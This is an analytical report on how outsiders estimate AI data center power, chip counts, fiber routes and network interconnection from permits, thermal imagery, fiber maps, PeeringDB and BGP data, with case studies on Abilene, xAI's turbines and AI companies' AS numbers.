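Epoch AI uses an IT overhead factor of 1.14 to cover computing equipment outside the AI servers. According to Nvidia's specifications, an eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kW (1.275 kW per chip) and an eight-chip A100 server up to 6.5 kW (about 0.81 kW per chip). For the Atlanta cluster, multiplying these per-chip figures by the number of chips of each type and applying the overhead gives 17.3 MW, which matches Globaia's figure.

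Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model, but chip counts are harder to obtain, so it more often starts from the IT power and calculates how many chips that power could run. It has to infer the type of chip from what the company was buying at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s.

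The chip count includes the error in the power estimate and also depends on a guess about the hardware. It can't be used to check the cooling model, because it was derived from that model rather than from independent evidence.

### Six estimates for Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene has unusually good documentation. Epoch AI has six sources for its total facility power, including direct reports of capacity and estimates from the cooling and chip models. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW because it judged that value the most trustworthy and consistent with the rest. A simple average could have given a different answer.

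The choice affects the estimated number of chips and when the campus would cross 1 GW. With a peak PUE of 1.4 and B200 chips that use 1.2 kW each before overheads, 147 MW would support about 50,000 chips per building. The range from 139 to 190 MW corresponds to about 48,000 to 65,000 chips. The campus would cross 1 GW with its sixth building at 190 MW per building, its seventh at 147 MW, or its eighth at 139 MW.

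Most sites have fewer sources, and several reports may repeat one company's figure. Comparing a permit with a recent image helps in such cases.

### The turbines around Memphis

xAI's gas turbines show how images and records correct each other. The company began installing turbines at Colossus 1, its first data center in Memphis, Tennessee, after announcing the project in June 2024. That August, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), an environmental law group, asked the Shelby County Health Department for permits for the site. The department found none, according to the group's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. Later that month, in its *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024), the group counted nearly 20 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 MW. Anyone relying on permits would have concluded that the site had no power plant.

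xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to run 15 turbines. In April, aerial photographs showed 35, as SELC announced in *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. Together they could produce up to 421 MW, according to De Chant (2025), in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running. An ordinary photograph couldn't settle the question, so SELC arranged another flight with a thermal camera, which showed more than 30 in operation.

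The permit described only the equipment that the county had chosen to regulate, which was less than what supplied the computers. The application was not necessarily false, because the health department considered the temporary turbines irrelevant to an application for 15 permanent ones, as Memphis Flyer reported. The county approved the 15 on July 2, 2025. A thermal image from the day before showed 24 turbines on the site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*.

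For Colossus 2, xAI put most of its turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI suggested the company may have wanted faster approval, TechSpot reported. A search of Tennessee's permits would have missed these turbines, and for a time a search of Mississippi's would have too. Mississippi regulators treated turbines on trailers as mobile equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit, and required no advance notice, according to Clubic's *Le data center xAI d’Elon Musk fonctionnerait avec près de 50 turbines*. SELC says the first public sign of the turbines was noise complaints from neighbors in November 2025.

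Reuters later obtained emails between the state regulator and xAI's consultants through a public records request and reported their contents in *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities*. By then, at least four different figures were in circulation.

| Date in 2026 | Turbines | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 27 | Turbines without permits that xAI acknowledged | Reuters |
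| March | 41 | Permanent turbines that Mississippi allowed xAI to build | Reuters |
| May | 46 | Turbines without permits in Southaven, as the state regulator confirmed | Clubic |
| July | 59 | Turbines without permits for Colossus 2, including 57 in Southaven | Reuters |

All four figures could be correct, because the number of temporary turbines grew and the 41 belonged to a separate plan. Adding the 41 to the 59 would be a mistake, because the permanent turbines may replace the temporary ones. None of the figures gives the power use of Colossus 2, since some turbines may be spares and the site may have other sources of electricity.

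The emails also mentioned equipment that nobody had found in images. Two of the 59 turbines were at another site, which Reuters could not locate. Thermal images can show whether the turbines in Southaven are running, and the news organization Floodlight flew a thermal drone there for *'A different set of rules'*. It used the same method in Vineland, New Jersey, where it found dozens of unpermitted gas generators running at DataOne, a partly finished data center, according to *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*.

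SELC represents the NAACP, a civil rights organization, in a lawsuit against xAI over the Southaven turbines, so it is not a neutral source. Its counts are more reliable here than its legal claims because other people can examine the photographs. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused on October 19, 2026, to dismiss the case, but that as of October 20 the court had not ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

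### Who owns the site, and who uses it?

Owners are easier to identify than tenants because someone has to be legally responsible for the property. An air-quality agency needs to know whom to fine and a county whom to tax, but neither usually needs to know who rents the computers. Confidentiality agreements can also keep the rental contract private.

A permit may name an unfamiliar company instead of its parent. Meta has used a company called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview, and xAI's subsidiary in Southaven is MZX Tech. An analyst can sometimes connect such a company to its parent through a shared address, the person who signed the application or a later announcement. Until then, the permit shows that a data center is planned but not who owns it.

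Different companies can develop a data center, provide its cloud service and use its computers. At Abilene, these are Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI, respectively. Someone who read only the permit application might identify only Crusoe. A company's financial support is also weak evidence of use. Floodlight calls the Vineland data center "Microsoft-backed," but that description doesn't show how much of its capacity Microsoft will use, or for what.

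Several tenants may share a building. xAI occupies only part of a building in Atlanta, so Globaia does not attribute all of the building's cooling to xAI. An estimate from the cooling units would give the combined power of all the tenants. The chip count from the tax documents is more useful here because it applies to xAI alone.

The best evidence of a tenant's identity is a statement from the tenant or from a partner with direct knowledge of the deal. Even such a statement may not reveal the tenant's share of the capacity. A cloud company can rent part of a campus to one AI developer and keep the rest for itself, and it can change the division later without changing the permit.

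Even when the tenant is known, it may not be training frontier models at the site. Reuters describes Colossus 2 as supporting the Grok chatbot "and other AI systems," which could refer to training models, answering users or both. The same chips can do both, and a company can switch from one use to the other without telling a regulator. The size of a site helps only a little in determining its use. A 17 MW cluster is too small to host one of today's largest training runs by itself, but it could contribute to one if a fast enough link connected it to other sites.

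## How are long-distance fiber routes reconstructed?

Satellites can't see buried cable, so researchers reconstruct long routes mostly from documents. The main example is the 2015 InterTubes map by Durairajan and colleagues, which covers 20 carriers. They were studying how well the internet would survive damage to its cables, but an analyst looking for a route between two AI campuses would start from the same kinds of records.

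Their map has 273 endpoints, generally cities, and 542 conduits. It has 2,411 links because the researchers counted each carrier in a conduit as a separate link. A link counted as long-haul if it met any of three tests: it was at least 30 miles long, it connected population centers of at least 100,000 people, or at least two carriers shared it. The researchers arrived at these thresholds by trial and error as they refined the map. The thresholds suit the networks of large carriers better than private ones. For example, a company's own 20-mile cable between campuses in two small towns would fail all three tests.

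### From nine carriers to twenty

The researchers began with nine carriers, including AT&T, Comcast, Level 3 and Zayo, whose published maps showed the actual path of each cable. Some of the maps were years old, and the researchers had to align some by hand with real geography. A map's age matters less than it would for most data because conduits rarely go out of use and carriers often pull new fiber through old ones. The nine carriers' maps supplied 267 of the 273 endpoints and 512 of the 542 conduits.

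The maps varied a lot in detail. EarthLink's contributed 370 links and Level 3's 336, but AT&T's only 57. AT&T is one of the largest American carriers, so its low number probably reflects what it chose to publish.

The second step was to check these paths against public records. The most useful concerned rights-of-way, the strips of land along which a company has permission to run a cable. The rules and the office that keeps the records differ from state to state, so an analyst first has to work out where to look. The researchers also used environmental impact statements, press releases and contracts between carriers. The table gives five examples.

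| Record | Why it exists | What it helped to show |
|---|---|---|
| Franchise agreement | A cable company needs local permission to operate | Cox appears to share a right-of-way with Comcast and Verizon in Fairfax County, Virginia |
| Road project document | Builders need to know which utilities are in the way | Comcast shares a right-of-way with telephone, power and gas companies near Orlando, Florida |
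| Fiber lease | Carriers rent fiber from one another | Cox uses Level 3's fiber between Ocala and Gainesville, Florida |
| Tax court document | A dispute can put private contracts on record | Several carriers share a route between Los Angeles and San Francisco |
| Settlement website | Landowners brought class actions over cables along railroads | Sprint, Level 3 and others laid fiber on railroad land |

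The researchers also treated a link as validated, even without a document, if it lined up with a known right-of-way or if several carriers' maps showed links along the same path. That is a lower standard than finding a permit or lease, because a line between two American cities will often run close to a road whether or not there is fiber beside it.

In the third step, they added 11 carriers, including Sprint, Cox and CenturyLink, whose maps showed which cities a cable joined but not its route. They provisionally placed each of these links along the closest known right-of-way, such as a road or railway. In the fourth step, they searched public records again to confirm or correct each placement. There are usually only a few possible rights-of-way between two cities, so ruling out the alternatives can be enough to identify the right one.

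For Sprint's link between Los Angeles and San Francisco, the researchers searched the web for the two cities, the names of two carriers and "fiber iru". An IRU, or indefeasible right of use, is a long-term contract to use particular strands in someone else's cable. The search led to the tax court document, which showed that Sprint and AT&T shared the route with three other carriers.

The link between Gainesville and Ocala took more steps to reconstruct. Cox's map didn't show the path, but the lease showed that Cox used Level 3's fiber there, and Level 3's map showed where that fiber ran. The researchers then found a news article about Comcast's use of 19,000 miles of Level 3 fiber. The article's map highlighted the same stretch, so they concluded that Comcast was in the conduit too. The lease directly supports Cox's use of the fiber. The exact path is a good inference from the lease and Level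 3's map, and Comcast's presence depends on the map in the news article.

The 11 extra carriers contributed 1,153 links, which the method placed in 347 conduits. Of those, 317 were already on the map and only 30 were new. Conduit sharing explains some of this overlap, but the method also adds to it. It initially places a link with no geographic data of its own along the nearest road or railway, where the first nine carriers' conduits often already lie.

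Durairajan and colleagues say their map is incomplete but consider it good enough for questions that don't depend on local detail within cities. Its routes looked much the same as those on commercial fiber maps, which typically covered five to seven national carriers. This similarity is limited support for the map's accuracy, because it wasn't clear where the sellers got their data, and the researchers suspected that everyone was using the same evidence.

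### Why fiber follows roads, railways and pipelines

A cable several hundred kilometers long may cross land belonging to many owners. A highway department, railroad or pipeline company already controls a continuous strip of land, so a carrier can negotiate with one organization instead of every landowner along the way. Roads also make it easier to bring in digging equipment and reach the cable for repairs.

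Durairajan and colleagues overlaid their conduit map on national maps of roads and railways and calculated what fraction of each conduit's path ran alongside them. Conduits followed roads more often than railways, and the match was closest when the researchers counted both. They published the result as a distribution rather than as one overall percentage, and described the share along roads as "significant".

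The measured match between fiber links and roads and railways is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers had placed some links along these routes and had treated a match with a right-of-way as evidence that a link was correctly placed. A test using only the nine carriers with detailed maps would be fairer, but the published distribution combines all 20.

Even the detailed maps may not be entirely independent of the roads. A fiber provider told Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues that some published maps contain "mock" routes, made from Google Maps driving directions to hide the real path from competitors (*Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure*, 2018). A mock route would match the road network perfectly. Bozkurt and colleagues knew of no case where a mock route's length was far from the true one, but the cable could still run beside a different road.

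Some conduits follow neither roads nor railways. One between Anaheim, California, and Las Vegas runs along a refined petroleum products pipeline, and one between Houston and Atlanta runs along natural gas liquids pipelines. Satellite images can occasionally help with buried routes if the analyst already has a map that indicates where to look. Near Laurel, Mississippi, a satellite image shows a right-of-way where Level 3's map has a cable but the transport maps have no road or railway.

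Knowing that fiber tends to follow roads helps most when both ends of a link are known. It narrows the possible paths to a few, but it doesn't show that any particular road has fiber beside it, and the shortest road isn't always the right one. In the InterTubes data, the best existing conduit path between two cities was also the best possible path along roads or railways in about 65% of cases. Many of the other existing paths were substantially longer.

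### Do the lengths match?

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the map three years later. They needed reliable lengths to work out how fast the internet could be if traffic always took the shortest cable, and the InterTubes team gave them its figures. The median conduit was 167 km long, about 20% longer than a straight line between its ends.

For 31 of the links, however, InterTubes gives only the straight-line distance because the path was unknown. Those links were 6% of the total but at least 33% of the distance on the map, because most were long east-west connections. An analyst trying to connect two campuses 1,000 km apart would soon run into this gap, though one interested in campuses a few streets or one county apart might never notice it.

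For the other links, Bozkurt and colleagues compared the lengths with data from four networks. Zayo publishes its routes in a file that anyone can open in mapping software. Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, had recently built its own backbone, and the researchers obtained its fiber routes. The other two were ESnet, which serves US government laboratories, and Internet2, which serves American universities.

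| Network | What the researchers measured | Comparison with InterTubes |
|---|---|---|
| Zayo | Routes on the ground, from the published file | In the median, the shortest route was 8% longer and the longest was 18% longer |
| Akamai | Routes on the ground, from detailed route data | Half of the links with a carrier in common were within 10%; a few were up to 300 km longer |
| ESnet and Internet2 | Cable, mostly from the delay of a light signal | Most were longer; among those, the median difference was 18% and the average was 30% |

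The file of Zayo's routes contained 112,854 km of long-haul fiber in 28,745 separate pieces, and the ends of neighboring pieces almost never met exactly. To measure the routes, the researchers first joined ends that were close together, usually within tens of meters but occasionally a few hundred. They then calculated the shortest path between each pair of cities, along with any alternatives they could see.

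The ESnet and Internet2 figures look worse than the others partly because they are based on fiber length, which is greater than the length of the conduit. Installers leave loops of spare fiber for repairs. For example, a low-delay route between Chicago and New York covers 1,253 km on the ground but contains 1,328 km of cable, or 6% more. Older links also include coils of special fiber that correct the spreading of light pulses, and these coils can add another 20 to 25%. Bozkurt and colleagues considered most of the differences plausible for these reasons. However, four links were more than 50% longer than on the InterTubes map, and a different route is a better explanation for those.

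The comparisons suggest that InterTubes gets many lengths about right and tends to underestimate the rest. Where Zayo's routes differed greatly from the map, they were always longer, probably because InterTubes lacked detailed paths for those links and used simplified lines that cut off bends.

### Using delay to test a route

The time a signal takes can expose a mistake in a map. At the speed of light in fiber, the round-trip time *t* over a cable of length *L* can't be less than

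t = 2L / 204,000 km/s

AT&T reported a round trip of 5 ms between Chicago and Indianapolis. On the InterTubes map, the shortest path over AT&T's links between those cities is 928 km, and a round trip over it would take at least 9.1 ms. So AT&T must have been using fiber that the map doesn't attribute to it. InterTubes shows a 323 km conduit between the two cities but doesn't list AT&T among its carriers. Bozkurt and colleagues found seven city pairs where AT&T's reported time was shorter than its mapped links allow. For eight of the 20 carriers, the links on the map don't form a connected network. The most likely explanation is that the map is missing some conduits and doesn't list every carrier in others.

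A round-trip time that is too long for a proposed route is much weaker evidence against it than one that is too short. The conduit between Salt Lake City and Phoenix is 944 km long, so a round trip should take about 9.3 ms. The best measurement was 15.1 ms, even though the list of routers showed no detour. Spare fiber and signal-correcting coils might add 35% or so, but the measured time was 63% longer than expected, and the researchers couldn't explain the rest.

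Companies sometimes add delay on purpose. Hibernia, a cable operator, added 440 km of slack to a route between New York and London so it could sell a slower, cheaper service to customers who weren't high-speed traders. A fiber provider told Bozkurt and colleagues that at least one route on the US mainland has added slack too. A short delay can therefore still rule out a long route, but a long delay may come from slack on a short one.

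### Several routes between the same cities

InterTubes gives the distance between Reno and Salt Lake City as 814 km. Zayo's file contains three routes, of 841, 921 and 1,019 km. The 841 km route is close enough in length that it could well be the conduit on the InterTubes map, but a customer's traffic might be on either of the others. For about 12% of the links that Bozkurt and colleagues checked, Zayo's shortest and longest routes differed by more than 100 km.

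This makes it hard to say how accurate the map is. InterTubes puts the conduit between Atlanta and Nashville at 405 km, while the shortest route in Zayo's file is 619 km. InterTubes may have the length wrong, or it may show a different conduit, perhaps one that belongs to another carrier. The lengths alone aren't enough to tell which.

A good match isn't conclusive either, because two roads in different places can be equally long. The measured delay on Akamai's link between Dallas and Miami was consistent with both candidate routes, one about 3,300 km long and the other 100 km longer. Delay was more helpful between Chicago and Atlanta, where the candidate routes differed in length by more than 600 km. The measured delay was 44% above the minimum for the shortest route but only 18% above the minimum for the longest, which makes the longest route more plausible.

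Even with detailed data on Akamai's fiber, Bozkurt and colleagues could establish the exact path of only 10 of its 19 long-haul links in the United States. An outsider who has only a published map should be more careful still. The evidence can support well a claim that a carrier has fiber between Reno and Salt Lake City, but showing that a particular customer's traffic follows the northern route usually requires a contract or a statement from the company.

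### Letting software draw the routes

InterTubes required people to read hundreds of documents, which would be hard to repeat for the whole world. Anderson et al. (2022) used a simpler method to build the Internet Geographic Database (iGDB) from public sources. They started with a collection of maps from more than 1,500 networks, but used them only to identify which places a cable connects. They left out the exact paths because many carriers regard them as a security risk. Their software assigns each place to the nearest of 7,342 cities and draws the shortest route by road between the connected ones.

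The result is 8,323 land routes, all inferred. The researchers compared the American ones with InterTubes by eye and found that they came within 25 miles of most of the conduits. That is close enough to estimate a length or to choose which counties' records to search. But a band of 25 miles on either side of a conduit can contain several highways and a railway, so it doesn't identify the right-of-way. The software also missed the conduit between Houston and Atlanta, as one would expect from a method that uses data on roads but not pipelines.

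iGDB also draws many routes where InterTubes has no conduit. Some may follow fiber that carriers laid after 2015 or that InterTubes missed, and others may not exist. Anderson et al. acknowledge that they can't validate the combined data, because there is no authoritative map to compare it with.

The list of endpoints is incomplete too. Operators often put a city abbreviation in a router's name, and Anderson et al. used these names to look for missing places. More than 80% of the locations they found this way weren't in the first version of iGDB. They found more than 104 missing cities for one carrier, Cogent. The software can't draw a route to a city that isn't on its list, so a missing line in iGDB is very weak evidence that no cable exists.

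### What operators publish now

There are still no public maps of land fiber as detailed as those of undersea cables. APNIC's *Open Fibre Data Standard and the visibility gap in network resilience* (2026), an article on the website of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reports that only some operators publish maps of their land networks. The available maps are often incomplete, outdated or in formats that are hard to combine. Many are images that an analyst has to trace by hand before measuring anything.

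*Introducing the Open Fibre Data Standard* (Song, 2025) describes a map of Africa's land fiber that took 10 years to compile from operators' maps, shareholder reports, World Bank studies and informal sources. Song estimates that the map is about 70% complete, and many of the networks on it need updating.

The Open Fibre Data Standard is meant to make this easier by giving operators a common format for describing their networks as points, such as the buildings where cables meet, and the spans between them. For each span, an operator can give the path, the owner of the physical cable, the companies that provide service over it, the number of strands and whether dark fiber is available. Other fields cover the date the span opened, the construction contract and the accuracy of the location data. The standard requires capacity in gigabits per second because operators had been using several units.

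The documentation illustrates this with an invented network in Ghana. Its span from Accra to Kumasi has 24 strands and 276 km of fiber. A fictional company, FibreCo, owns the cable, and another, FastWeb, provides services over it and leases out dark fiber. If real carriers published records like this, analysts could skip much of the work that InterTubes required.

It isn't clear how many operators publish data in the standard. Its backers include the World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union and the Internet Society, as well as two companies that run fiber networks in Africa, Liquid Intelligent Technologies and CSquared. But neither Song's presentation nor APNIC's article names an operator that publishes data in it. Song shows maps from carriers in the United States, South Africa, Ukraine and elsewhere, but labels only one, from Connected Coast in Canada, as open data.

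Better maps would help operators as well as outsiders. When Cyclone Gabrielle hit New Zealand in 2023, some fiber paths that had looked separate turned out to follow the same transport corridors or share other physical risks. Sahoo and Acharya (2026) report in *Disjoint in Name Only* that complete data on the physical resources behind a network path remain unavailable outside the carriers. They also warn that a reconstructed map carries over errors from every step of its reconstruction.

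The 2015 InterTubes map doesn't include the fiber that companies have laid for AI sites since then, which is a growing problem for anyone studying AI. The conduits it does show are probably still in the ground.

### A conduit doesn't show who holds the strands

One company may own a conduit and another the cable inside it. A third may hold an indefeasible right of use (IRU) for some of the strands, and a fourth may rent only capacity on a single strand. A line on a carrier's map can represent any of these arrangements. Zayo's file, for instance, includes fiber that Zayo owns and fiber it leases from other carriers.

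The route does not identify the user either, because 486 of the 542 conduits on the InterTubes map were shared by at least two of the 20 carriers. The map's lists of carriers are also incomplete. For one conduit with 18 known carriers, Durairajan and colleagues found signs of 13 more in router names from internet measurements. A company that used dark fiber only for its own training traffic might not appear in such measurements.

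Two maps that CenturyLink once published show that traffic between two cities does not always follow the most direct fiber. Its fiber map had a direct cable between Boise, Idaho, and Portland, Oregon, but its map of the optical circuits it had set up showed no direct circuit between them. Both cities had circuits to the Seattle area instead, a path about 65% longer. Bozkurt and colleagues measured a round trip of 13.5 ms between Boise and Portland, about twice the minimum for the direct cable, and the detour would explain part of the excess. Someone with only the fiber map would probably have assumed that traffic took the direct cable. CenturyLink had removed the circuit map from its original web page by the time the study appeared.

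The Open Fibre Data Standard would fill only part of this gap. Its example lists the cable's owner, the service provider and the number of strands, but not the customers who lease the strands. To identify those customers, an analyst needs a contract or a statement from one of the parties. The lease that revealed Cox's use of Level 3's fiber was on the city of Ocala's public documents website. A lease between a carrier and an AI company may never pass through a city government, in which case neither company has to publish it.

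## What do peering databases and BGP announcements show?

A company can keep a fiber lease secret, but if it wants other networks to connect to it, it has to tell them where. Many companies do this through PeeringDB, a non-profit database that network operators fill in themselves. Once two networks connect, they announce routes to each other over BGP, and public archives keep copies of many of these announcements. Both sources describe whole networks rather than single buildings or cables, so they show more about how an AI company connects to the rest of the internet than about how it connects its own campuses.

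### What a PeeringDB record contains

CoreWeave is a cloud company that rents out GPUs, the type of chip most AI developers use for training. Its PeeringDB entry, *CoreWeave*, last updated in April 2026, lists 20 facilities across eight countries, in 18 cities including Atlanta, Dallas, Frankfurt and Oslo. Other networks can connect to CoreWeave at these facilities, but its GPUs may be elsewhere.

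The record also lists 30 ports at 15 internet exchanges. Twenty-eight of the ports are 100 Gbps and two are 400 Gbps, for a total of 3.6 Tbps. Capacity is an upper limit on traffic, and CoreWeave doesn't disclose how much it sends or receives.

The last main part of the record is the peering policy. CoreWeave decides case by case whether to peer with a network at an exchange. For a private connection, it requires at least two 100 Gbps links and enough traffic to reach 50 Gbps during the busiest 5% of the month. The record doesn't show which companies have met these requirements, because PeeringDB doesn't list private connections.

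The record lists 200 IPv4 prefixes, or blocks of addresses, for CoreWeave. This number is a limit that other operators can set on their routers to catch mistakes, not a count of the blocks CoreWeave holds.

PeeringDB's administrators approve new networks, exchanges and facilities. Larger exchanges have software that updates the entries automatically, according to *Global Internet public peering capacity of interconnection* (2022).

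Networks have a reason to keep their entries accurate, since potential partners check them. In its PeeringDB entry, *Apple Inc*, Apple states that it requires an accurate entry from any network that wants to peer with it. Hurricane Electric, a large carrier, "nearly always" requires an up-to-date one. Operators also use the data to configure their routers, so a wrong address can stop a connection from working. None of this gives a company a reason to report a private cable between two of its own campuses.

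### How complete and accurate is it?

The entries that exist in PeeringDB are mostly accurate. *traIXroute* (2016) cites a check in which 99% of the correctly formatted addresses in PeeringDB matched those on real routers. Operators submitted the data for the 256 routers in the sample, so it probably favors careful operators. *Global Internet public peering capacity of interconnection* found fewer outliers in the port data from 2019 onward.

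Coverage is a bigger problem. In June 2024, PeeringDB had data on 30,504 networks, while a ranking based on BGP data had 76,351, according to *Peering Partner Recommendation for ISPs using Machine Learning* (2025). PeeringDB therefore covered at most 40% of the ranked networks. Many of the missing ones are probably small companies that buy internet service from a provider and have no interest in peering. But some exchange members are missing too, including a game developer and a hosting company on a member list from Euro-IX, an association of exchanges.

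*A Comparative Look into Public IXP Datasets* (2016) compared three databases of internet exchange members with BGP data from 77 exchanges. At those exchanges, only 53% of the memberships listed in PeeringDB or Euro-IX appeared in both. Across the two databases' full data, the overlap was 40%, so the 77 exchanges may be better documented than most. The study concluded that even the combined databases could be largely incomplete.

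A correct entry can also mislead readers about where a network's equipment is. A company can join an exchange from another city by renting a connection to it, which is called remote peering. *Kirin* (2022) describes this as the norm. So CoreWeave's port at an Amsterdam exchange doesn't by itself prove that it has a router in the city. The facility list is better evidence, because CoreWeave states there that it is present in a building in Amsterdam.

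### How an announcement reaches a collector

When a company wants the rest of the internet to reach a block of addresses, its routers announce the block to neighboring networks. Each network that passes the announcement on adds its own AS number to the front. The list of numbers, called the AS path, shows which networks traffic would cross to reach the block.

Network operators choose and announce routes largely according to who pays whom. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, while peers usually exchange traffic for free. An operator therefore prefers routes through its customers, who pay it for the traffic, then routes through peers, and finally routes through providers, whom it must pay. It announces its customers' routes to everyone, but announces routes from peers and providers only to its customers, because otherwise it would carry traffic between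 two networks that don't pay it. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) uses these two rules to predict routes across the whole internet.

The main public archives are RouteViews, run by the University of Oregon, and the Routing Information Service (RIS), run by the RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East. Both gather data with collectors, servers that connect to a network as a border router would but only receive announcements (*Isolario*, 2016). For each announcement, a collector records the address block, the AS path, the arrival time and any labels that operators attached.

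Vantage points are the routers that supply collectors with routes. By May 2023, RIS had 1,526 and RouteViews had 1,071, according to *Measuring Internet Routing from the Most Valuable Points* (2024). About a third of them sent a route for nearly every address block on the internet. Bates, Smith and Huston (2026) counted 77,933 autonomous systems in January 2026. Even if every vantage point belonged to a different autonomous system, only about 3% of these networks would send routes directly to the two projects' collectors.

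### A private link that no collector records

This example uses four invented networks. North and South are carriers that peer with each other. Cloud is a customer of North, and Lab is a customer of South. Cloud and Lab also have a private peering link. Both carriers send all their routes to a collector.

Lab announces its addresses to South and to Cloud. South passes the route on to North because Lab is South's customer. North learned the route from South, a peer, so it passes the route only to its own customers, including Cloud, and to the collector. Cloud has two routes to Lab and uses the direct one. It doesn't announce the direct route to North, because that would mean offering to carry its own provider's traffic. Announcements of Cloud's addresses travel the same way in the opposite direction.

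| Network | Its path to Cloud | Its path to Lab | Sends routes to the collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | North–Cloud | North–South–Lab | Yes |
| South | South–North–Cloud | South–Lab | Yes |
| Cloud | None needed | Cloud–Lab | No |
| Lab | Lab–Cloud | None needed | No |

Traffic between Cloud and Lab uses their private link and crosses neither carrier. An analyst working from the collector's data would instead draw a chain from Cloud to North to South to Lab, and conclude that the traffic crosses both carriers. All three links in that chain are real, and the data contains no sign of a missing fourth. More vantage points at North and South wouldn't reveal the private link. It would appear only if Cloud, Lab or a customer of one of them sent its routes to a collector.

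Real data has the same gap on a large scale. *On the importance of Internet eXchange Points for today's Internet ecosystem* (2013) reported that a single European exchange had more peering links than researchers had assumed existed on the whole internet. In an early survey for *AS Relationships*, network operators compared their real neighbors with those in BGP data. For half of the highly connected networks, the BGP data was missing more than 70.5% of the links, and most of the missing links were between peers. The study found that these gaps did not greatly change the internet's overall statistics, but they matter much more for finding out whether two particular companies have a link.

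Coverage has improved since then. Packet Clearing House collects routes at about a third of the world's public exchanges. But *Bias in Internet Measurement Platforms* (2023) reports that collectors still often miss links at exchanges and links to the networks that deliver web content. They presumably also miss these kinds of links for cloud companies that connect directly to many partners.

### How researchers tell customers from peers

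BGP announcements don't include the business relationship between two networks, so researchers infer it from which routes each network passes on. In the example, South has a route to Cloud that came through North. If the analyst already knows that North and South are peers, Cloud must be North's customer, since North would not give a peer any other kind of route. By the same reasoning, Lab is a customer of South.

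It is hard to establish that North and South are peers in the first place. Algorithms generally start by identifying the largest carriers, which don't buy service from anyone, and work outward. A common measure of size is transit degree, the number of neighbors a network has on paths where it appears in the middle. Transit degree depends on which paths the collectors see as well as on the network itself. *PARI* (2019) found that 53 collectors each observed fewer than 30,000 links, while 22 observed more than 50,000, and that most links were visible to only one collector. Losing a collector could therefore change both a network's apparent size and the inferred relationships.

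Relationships between networks also change constantly and are often more complex than "customer" or "peer", according to *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023). For instance, two companies might peer in Europe while one pays the other in Asia. The relationship labels in these datasets are inferred from observed announcements.

### Addresses, registrations and certificates

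Five regional registries hand out AS numbers and blocks of IP addresses. Their records name the holder and give a postal address, which is usually an office. The directory pages *AS399358* and *AS401864*, for example, list registered addresses in San Francisco for Anthropic and OpenAI. A company can use its IP addresses on machines anywhere, so these records don't show that either company has computers in San Francisco.

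The company that holds a block of IP addresses may not be the one that announces it. In August 2025, RIPE NCC's *Prefix Overview* (2025) listed an Anthropic address as the contact for abuse reports on a block that Amazon's network announced. IPinfo's *Autonomous System details* shows Anthropic's network announcing a block of 256 addresses listed under the name of Mitel, a telephone equipment company. Anthropic may have bought or leased that block, or the record may be out of date.

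Commercial databases are meant to locate addresses more precisely, but the one RIPE NCC consulted placed the Amazon-announced block only in the United States. Some addresses have no single location. Netify's *Claude* reports that Anthropic's chatbot uses anycast, in which machines in several places share one address and the network sends each user to one of them, often the nearest.

Operators also use routing registries to record the routes they plan to announce, and others use these records to filter out mistakes. These registries overlap and copy from one another. According to a message on a RIPE NCC mailing list, similar entries elsewhere could partly hide the removal of one North American database. A registry entry may therefore remain after the arrangement it describes has ended.

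Routing certificates are better evidence because the holder of a block has to sign them. Each one gives the block, the AS that may announce it, and the smallest pieces that AS may divide it into. In a list from rpki-client (2025), for example, one network may announce a block whole or in halves. If an AI developer signed a certificate for a cloud company's network, the certificate would confirm that the two had an arrangement for those addresses. It wouldn't show which data center used them, because certificates have no field for location.

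### Which AI companies have their own networks?

Several AI developers and GPU cloud companies have AS numbers, but they use them very differently. The details below for xAI come from PeeringDB's *xAI*, and those for Anthropic come from *AS 399358*, a page by CAIDA, a research group that infers relationships between networks from BGP data. The second OpenAI number and the one for Together Computer, which rents out GPUs as Together AI, come from DB-IP's *ASN Directory*.

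| Company | AS number | What the public records list |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 33425 | 30 exchange ports; 20 facilities in 18 cities |
| xAI | 63179 | Two exchange ports of 100 Gbps each; facilities in Atlanta and in Ashburn, Virginia |
| Anthropic | 399358 | 768 IPv4 addresses; two providers, no peers and no customers |
| OpenAI | 401864 and 401518 | No announced addresses under the first number |
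| Together Computer | 401506 | Registration only |

xAI's record would mislead anyone who used it to find the company's main data centers. It includes neither Memphis, where the Colossus sites are, nor Southaven, where most of the turbines for Colossus 2 stand. xAI has also had a cluster in Atlanta, but the record doesn't show that the cluster connects to the listed facility there.

xAI's ports are also too small to connect training sites. One step of a Llama-scale run lasts about 6 seconds and produces 812 GB of gradients, which the ports would need about 32 seconds to move at their combined 200 Gbps. If xAI synchronizes that much data between sites at every step, it must use links that the record doesn't list. Even CoreWeave's 30 ports together have about a fourteenth of the capacity that Epoch AI assumes for one pair of fiber strands.

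Both of xAI's facilities and both of its exchanges also appear in CoreWeave's record. This much overlap is ordinary and gives no reason to suspect a special link between the companies. Sahoo and Acharya compared 47 large operators in PeeringDB by dividing the number of facilities that two operators shared by the number that at least one of them listed. The average was 0.094 for pairs in the same region and 0.024 for pairs in different regions. For xAI and CoreWeave, the result is 2/20, or 0.10, though the comparison is rough because xAI lists only two facilities.

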